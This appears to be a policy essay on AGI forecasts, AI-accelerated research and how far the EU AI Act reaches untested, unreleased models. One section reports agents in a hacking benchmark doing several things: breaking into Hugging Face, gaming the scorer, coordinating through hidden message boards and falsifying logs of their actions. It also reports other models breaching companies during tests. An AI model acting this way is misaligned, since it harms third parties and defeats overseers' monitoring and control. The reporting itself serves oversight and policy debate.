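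At the launch, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than eight months later, and before Astra's release, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The increase, from 6 projects to 38, is fast progress from a very low start. But a model that solves research mathematics and still fails five in six freelance projects has just the uneven abilities that sceptics describe.

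Some failures are easy to miss. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Fable 5's engagement ring design was far better than earlier attempts, but a jeweller would still have found it unprofessional. The researchers' AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, whereas people had passed 6.25 per cent. Developers who rely on models to mark other models' work may therefore overestimate their progress.

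The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt cost that much, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. Someone would also have to pick out the acceptable results. The cost may fall quickly, so it gives clients a reason to wait but does not cast doubt on the route.

The index also casts doubt on task length as a measure of ability, because the models' success rates did not fall as tasks took humans longer. A model that can make digital art in minutes that would take a person hours may still fail to transcribe a short piece of music. METR's horizon may therefore be a good guide to performance on software tasks but a poor guide to performance on remote work in general.

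Epoch tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November neither the newer versions nor any of four other models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The staff who marked the work had a reason to be strict, since the models might replace them, but they also know what the job requires.

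Even much higher scores on paid tasks wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole occupation. Brand and Burnham explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a professional's work is deciding what needs doing. The benchmarks are therefore easier than the jobs themselves, and models still fail most of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index.

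Models seem to be improving steadily at simpler work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement with little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be partly due to its scoring, since squaring the ratio of actions keeps a model's score near zero until the model becomes fairly efficient.

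### Models that help to build models

In 2026, the evidence has changed most on whether today's models can do much of the research needed to build an AGI. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it.

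When AI does more of the work, progress doesn't necessarily speed up, because the part that people still do may hold a company back. Anthropic has therefore set an early warning threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

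An outside assessment has since come closer to finding a doubling. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data and the scores of unreleased models. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

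METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If that guess is right, without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of 1.9 times.

There are good reasons to treat the estimate cautiously:

- Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
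- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports both caveats.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

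Employees' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, while the company as a whole moved perhaps twice as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a smaller effect. Researchers randomly assigned people to make a training program run faster with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

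The models do much worse when they have to decide what good research is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models may do better. The original authors also had their own answers in mind, which could have made them harder to please.

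Both findings can be true, because people at Anthropic choose the questions and judge the answers while Claude makes the work in between much faster. That supports the claim that today's models will speed up the search for AGI, whatever its design turns out to be, but not yet the claim that they can carry out the search alone.

### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because the forecasters have different events in mind.

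| Forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | the same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "first general AI system", which must also pass a test of robotics | October 2032 |
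| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "weakly general AI", a set of much easier tests | August 2028 |

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but people often quote the date without this condition. The median expert gave the condition an 80 per cent chance, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or about 40 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different people. The institute's definition is also very demanding, since one occupation in which AI is only average would be enough to delay the date. A system could meet OpenAI's definition, which covers *most* economically valuable work, years earlier.

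The institute itself warns that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its earlier forecasts also underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

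Other cautious forecasts have turned out too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Early that year, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the growth of time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026. In the summer, Alberto extrapolated the trend in ARC-AGI-3 scores in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and projected saturation by the end of the year, but scores with the provider's harness reached saturation in early September.

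Optimists have made worse mistakes about ordinary work. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Two years later, the best models scored less than 1 per cent on games that untrained people could finish. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus quotes a 2025 claim that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take more than an hour. He thought the claim absurd, and he was right to reject it, because the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent by the following spring.

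Sceptics have mostly underestimated AI on tasks with checkable answers, while optimists have mostly overestimated it on the messier work that makes up people's jobs. A forecaster who uses progress in mathematics to predict when architecture will be automated is therefore likely to pick too early a date. Using failures in architecture to predict a limit in mathematics will lead to the opposite error, and models may already have passed the predicted limit.

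Some of the boldest sceptical forecasts can't be tested yet, because Karpathy's decade ends in 2035 and Bouchard's forecast runs to the end of 2032. At the other extreme, Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings would put fully automated AI research less than a year away. METR's researchers saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said they weren't confident of that conclusion.

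### Results that would change minds

For people who doubt the route, the most telling result would be an agent that started an ordinary job at a company, took corrections from its colleagues for six months, and improved about as much as a new employee without anyone retraining it or rewriting its notes. That would remove Sutton and Karpathy's main objection. Chollet's supporters should be impressed if a model did well on a new kind of ARC test in the test's first week, with the standard harness, before any developer could train on the format. If researchers with unpublished papers accepted agents' research without knowing who had done it, it would be hard to maintain that models only speed up other people's ideas.

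The clearest warning for supporters of the current approach would be a slowdown despite continued spending. At the present rate, METR's time horizon should reach about 400 hours in November 2027. If it reached only 80 hours by then, the doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to a year. Supporters should also worry if scores on the Remote Labor Index stayed below, say, 30 per cent for two more years while models kept saturating mathematics and coding tests, because that would mean skill with checkable problems was not spreading to other work. If Anthropic's pace fell back to its old level while Claude led most of the research, the feedback loop would be much weaker than supporters expect.

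A success for LeCun's alternative would be more ambiguous. If a world model trained mainly on video could control robots far better than any language model, he would be right that language models were the wrong design for that part of intelligence. But its developers would probably have used language models to write the code and run the experiments, and to judge how much those models contributed, one would need to know how much longer the work would have taken without them.

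## Loss of control before AGI, and the law's reach before release

Legislators don't need to know whether general-purpose models will lead to AGI before acting if models well short of AGI can pose the dangers people fear from it. Loss of control is the hardest test of that idea, because people associate it so closely with AGI. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. These incidents happened during testing, but the AI Act's duties normally begin when a company places a model on the market.

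### The July attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

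The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

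OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining a limited amount of private data.

The investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning they wrote out before acting. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw offers no way into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

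The attack was also unnecessary. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks days earlier.

Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. According to METR, they did so because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some tried out ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found traces of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These trials were small, and where agents gave a reason, it was to trick the scoring program rather than people.

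METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't study whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most to someone worried about AGI.

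### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in these incidents, four of them affecting the same organisation. The six runs amount to about one in 23,500.

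Claude acted for a different reason than OpenAI's agents did. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude was searching for hidden information during an exercise and mistook real systems for part of it. Shah and colleagues would class this as a mistake rather than misalignment. They expected mistakes to cause fewer disasters because ordinary testing catches them, but this mistake happened during testing. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic didn't find it until late July.

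The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Google made a third disclosure in September. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials that it guessed and believed to be within the test's scope. METR cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. The report covers unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

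A pattern now seems likely, but only for cybersecurity work, since these were tests in which people had asked the models to break into systems. The tests provide much less evidence about how often an agent would break into a system while doing other work, such as accounting.

### Early loss of control, or a badly run test

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, added that it "might be the last one we get". On this reading, general-purpose models have already begun to escape human control. They bypassed technical barriers, worked together and took dangerous actions that nobody had directed.

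None of this required an AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was comparable in scale to the research model, still did badly that summer on games that untrained people can finish. The attack took skill with computers, persistence and many copies working at once. It also took some generality, since the agents read a research paper about the benchmark, wrote notes for each other and divided up the work, which a fixed-purpose hacking program couldn't have done.

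The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test badly. It gave agents impossible tasks and no good way to give up, let them share a service that connected them, and missed the signs of trouble. Staff had noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The cybersecurity research firm IANS takes a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), as did LeCun when he called the test environments leaky. If they are right, AI companies need better containment and monitoring, similar to those in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and lawmakers can require both without a theory of intelligence.

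Weak security doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July and blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents looked for new ones and had found them by the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. It concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

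The two explanations lead to different rules. If the fault lay in the test, a rule on isolation and monitoring would deal with most of the problem. If training produced the behaviour, the law also has to consider how companies train their models and whether they should keep using a model that behaves this way. The first explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better, while both are needed to explain OpenAI's.

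Whether the July attack counts as loss of control under the Code of Practice depends on whether one emphasizes the ability to direct a model or the ability to shut it down. OpenAI couldn't direct these agents. It could shut them down, but only once it knew what they were doing. Its staff began to find out on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The attack had already faded on 12 July because many agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an external process stopped them but doesn't know which one.

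So agents well short of AGI can act outside human direction for days. The incidents don't show that people would be unable to stop them, and the argument about AGI was so urgent because it concerned harm that nobody could stop or reverse. Legislators can now cite recent evidence for rules on containment, but they would still have to rely on forecasts to justify banning a whole kind of AI.

Other laws may not fill the gap. Hacking offences generally require that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI did. The EU's product liability rules let manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that this raises the question of whether making that claim is enough, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

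### Research and testing under the AI Act

Two exclusions in Article 2 of the AI Act stand in the way of applying it to these incidents.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. A company whose agent gets out by accident isn't conducting such a test, so this exception doesn't bring the escape under the Act.

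Article 2(6) excludes models and systems specifically built and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A university's model for studying proteins could qualify. A general-purpose model probably could not, since it hardly has a sole purpose. Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which remains under the Act once the system is in service. On his reading, a company that uses a model to develop its next commercial model would struggle to claim the exclusion. The company could reply that finding a better way to train neural networks is science, whoever profits from it, and the Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research.

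Lawyers can quote Recital 97 both for and against applying the law to models that a company uses in-house. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The recital also includes the definition's exception for research models and prototypes that aren't yet on the market.

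Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, takes a narrower view of the Act in a Platform Law Blog post on slowing the development of the most advanced AI. He concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, so an incident in a controlled test may escape it. He doesn't expect much help from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it hardly applies to an internal model that isn't part of a platform's service.

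Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 16 September, that the law may cover even models that are never released to the public. She concludes that companies can't assume a model is exempt because they only use it in-house.

Pistillo had made the case for that conclusion nine months earlier. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. It applies to general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market, which seems to exclude a model used only in-house. But to write code or run experiments, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, and these make it part of a system. When the company starts using that system, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under recital 97, and the duties for models apply. Otherwise,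 he argues, the Act would cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

The argument's weak point is its heavy reliance on a recital, which can't create a duty by itself. Recital 109 seems to exempt anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research, but Pistillo himself rejects this reading because a recital can't override the narrower wording of Article 2(6). A court might reject his use of recital 97 for the same reason. The phrase "in the Union" is a further obstacle, because a company could confine its most advanced model to offices in California.

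The European Commission favours a broad reading, and told Soares that the duties for advanced models begin with the large pre-training run and last until the company retires the model. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the same position in the Commission's guidelines, which treat everything the provider develops from one large pre-training run as part of a single model's lifecycle. If a research prototype and a commercial model came from the same run, the prototype's behaviour in a test could therefore fall under the commercial model's duties. OpenAI has described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether the two shared a pre-training run.

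The Code of Practice follows the same approach. Its signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing or using the model only if they judge those risks acceptable. Their report to the AI Office must describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop the model over the next six months. Pistillo warns that a duty to assess a model before its release is different from a duty to assess one that the company will never release.

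The table compares a narrow reading close to Huijts's with a broad one that combines Pistillo's view and the Commission's.

| What the company does with the model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Offers it in the EU | covered | covered |
| Tests it and releases it later | covered once released | covered from the start of pre-training |
| Tests a prototype and never releases it | outside | outside, unless it shares a pre-training run with a released model |
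| Uses it in-house for AI research and never releases it | outside | covered if the use is in the EU, unless the research is purely scientific |

As far as outsiders can tell, the main model in the July attack belongs in the third row. Even the broad reading may not cover it, although it did the most damage of any model in these incidents. That might change if OpenAI was already using the model internally. METR didn't investigate whether it would have contributed indirectly to commercial models, for instance by generating training data for them. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to bring under the Act because it is a commercial product, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

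### If the first AGI stays in the laboratory

This gap would matter most if a company built an AGI, because the company would probably use it before selling it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon, a six-month lead would let a company's best internal model handle tasks about three times as long as those any model on sale could handle.

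The most valuable use of such a model might be to build a better one. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Andrš considers the question of internal models especially important for AI that develops its own successors. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for research and releases it in July. Its report on the model is due at the AI Office by July, and by then the model may have helped to design a successor. On the narrow reading, the company had no duty to explain any of this to a regulator while it was happening. It would normally have to notify the Commission that the model had passed 10^25 FLOP, but if the definition doesn't cover research models, it could argue that this duty didn't apply either.

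A company might also keep the model from its competitors and sell only what the model produced, such as software or designs for new drugs. Recital 97 would make it hard to call that a purely internal process, because the model would be essential to the company's products. But the company could still argue that it had never placed the model on the market.

Product safety law assumes that a product is harmless until somebody sells or uses it. This is nearly true of lifts and toys, but not of an AI agent that can reach other people's computers during a test. An intelligent enough agent could do the most harm before its release, when the fewest people know its abilities and the company may have switched off its safeguards to measure them.

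California's SB 53 addresses this more directly. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own models, so it applies whether or not those models are released. Its incident reports would help less. The July attack might not have been reportable, because it injured nobody and the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program.

A rule for internal models also has drawbacks. Researchers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and if every prototype needed a full set of documents, companies might run fewer tests and learn of a model's abilities only after release. That is a good reason to exempt small experiments and models that pose no danger, but not a test that runs tens of thousands of capable agents with some safeguards off.

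### The Commission's questions to the companies

The Commission has begun to act as though the AI Act covers at least some incidents in testing. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report that the Act required.

After its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. It asked how they protect their models against security threats, whether they let independent experts test the models, and how they monitor them after release. The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

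On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents. It asked how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

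If she is right, a duty to report incidents isn't enough. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first breach, and it started looking only because OpenAI had been caught out. The law would also have to require companies to search their records regularly.

Some of the AI Office's questions came from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission appointed them in June 2026, and they held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. On 23 November they discussed subjects including loss of control, cyber risks, manipulation and weapons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They were still deciding the scope of their initial work at that point.

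On 16 November two of the EU's own advisory bodies, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice, and that the EU should enforce the AI Act fully and avoid weakening existing law. They would let low-risk uses develop quickly but require stronger testing and human oversight where a system is highly autonomous or its effects are hard to reverse. Autonomy and irreversibility are what make loss of control worrying, and a regulator can assess both without deciding whether a system is an AGI. The advisers also want the EU to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them, and to learn from near misses.

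Three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make a similar demand in an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. As Uuk reports, the organisations point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company used, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

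Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that she would bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Huijts warns that an agreement between competitors to slow down could breach EU competition law, particularly if it kept newcomers out. But he thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible.

The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting refers to its "first enforcement actions" but mentions no formal investigation or fine. Virkkunen had said earlier that month that investigations were possible. Anyone investigating the July attack would first have to decide whether the Act covers the research model. Even if it does, the AI Office's strongest powers are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, and OpenAI never put this model on that market. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted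 the model on its own initiative.

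## How a law can pick out the models that matter

A law that applied before release would still need a way to select the models it covers, because developers have published more than a million AI models and most are harmless. It could select them by whether they qualify as AGI or superintelligence, how broad their abilities are, how much compute was used to train them, or whether they show dangerous capabilities in tests. Legislators have tried versions of all four approaches.

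### Naming AGI or superintelligence

The United States has written AGI into law, though only as a subject to study. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the defence act for 2026 that became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026. The committee must propose a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

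The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. The missing definition does little harm, because the section imposes no duties on companies and the committee can consider several meanings. Congress didn't have to decide whether LeCun is right about language models, because the section's list of technologies that could enable AGI includes today's leading models, world models and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.

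Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did define their term in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill they introduced that September. An "artificial superintelligence" must have all three of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
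- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

A company could argue about the last of these for years, since it depends on what a system might do. But no company's duties depend on the definition. The bill uses the term only in instructions to the Department of Energy. The department would run a testing programme, tell Congress whether AI might reach superintelligence, and prepare options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Developers would have to take part in the programme if they trained a system with more than 10^26 operations, or took steps to begin doing so. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day.

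Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

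The first alternative is much easier to meet than Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, because it requires only a broad range of tasks and no autonomy. Anyone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that leading models already have human-level intelligence should conclude that the bill would ban products that millions of people use. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The Supreme Court did this in 2015 to a clause about violent felonies, and a prison sentence that depended on the meaning of "broad range" would be open to the same challenge.

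Sanders and Casar instead chose a numerical threshold for their proposed pause on advanced AI. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a new federal agency was ready to review them. The bills were still in committee in November and lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. But the Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the sponsors may well try again.

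### "Super Intelligence" as the official word for AI

President Trump has given a similar term a different meaning. His executive order of 29 September 2026, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the change by citing the abilities of the most advanced systems, but defines the new term as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence.

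That statute (U.S. Code, *Definitions*) covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It would include both a spam filter and COMPAS, the statistical program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending.

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute, puts no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. But it gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a proposed legal definition reflecting the abilities of advanced systems. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress could enact it. Sputnik's *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) reports that, on the day the proposal was due, Trump wrote that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial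 markets, would soon make the term mandatory.

Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, objects that the term "Super Intelligence" "exaggerates the current capacities of AI", The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports. The term also makes a ban on superintelligence harder to discuss. Sanders and Casar's bill has its own definition, so there is no direct legal conflict, but a voter who hears officials call every AI program "Super Intelligence" could easily think the bill would ban them all.

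### A prediction that nobody can check

The AI Act doesn't mention AGI, but the president of the European Commission has come close to predicting it. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* on 20 May 2025, she used AI to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that it now expected this "already next year".

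On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists sent a letter asking the European Commission's president to withdraw her claim about AI, which they said relied on technology executives' marketing (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They also wanted the Commission to seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). A week later, the letter had more than 200 signatories (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025).

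The scientists were right to ask for evidence, whether or not von der Leyen's prediction came true. The "next year" she referred to is almost over, and the outcome is still unclear. Her supporters can cite Astra's results in research mathematics, and her critics can cite the freelance projects that models still fail. Both can be right, because she never said what would count as approaching human reasoning. This matters little in a speech about budgets, but if a company faced a fine for building such a system, its lawyers would mainly argue about whether the system qualified.

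### Enforcing a word without a test

A ban on AGI would require a company to know before training whether a model would be an AGI, and a regulator to prove afterwards that it was. Experts who define AGI differently could honestly give opposite testimony about the same model. The company would have most of the evidence, and it would have an incentive to tell investors that AGI is close and the regulator that it is far away.

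Defenders of such a term can answer that law often relies on vague words. No statute lists everything that "reasonable care" requires of a driver, but courts can apply the phrase because they have many earlier cases to compare and usually judge an accident that has already happened. With AGI there would be no earlier cases, and the campaigners' main argument is that the first accident might be irreversible.

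A law could also appoint a panel of experts to decide whether a model is AGI. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract gave each of them rights that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have done so. A panel created by law would still need a test for AGI, and a company whose product it banned would ask what the test was.

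The best argument for using the term "AGI" in law is that it names what its defenders fear. A company can change its method to stay below a numerical threshold, but if it builds an AGI, the term still applies. This supports using the term to set a law's aim, or to let a regulator act when a numerical rule has missed something, but not as the only trigger for a prison sentence.

### Four ways to measure breadth

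The AI Act's lower tier depends on a model's breadth, which the Act calls "significant generality". Companies had trouble with this idea from the start. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45 per cent said their systems were general-purpose under the 2022 draft and 13 per cent weren't sure. They compare four ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose.

| Approach | What a regulator would measure | Main difficulty |
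|---|---|---|
| Quantity | how many distinct tasks the model can do | somebody must keep an official list of tasks |
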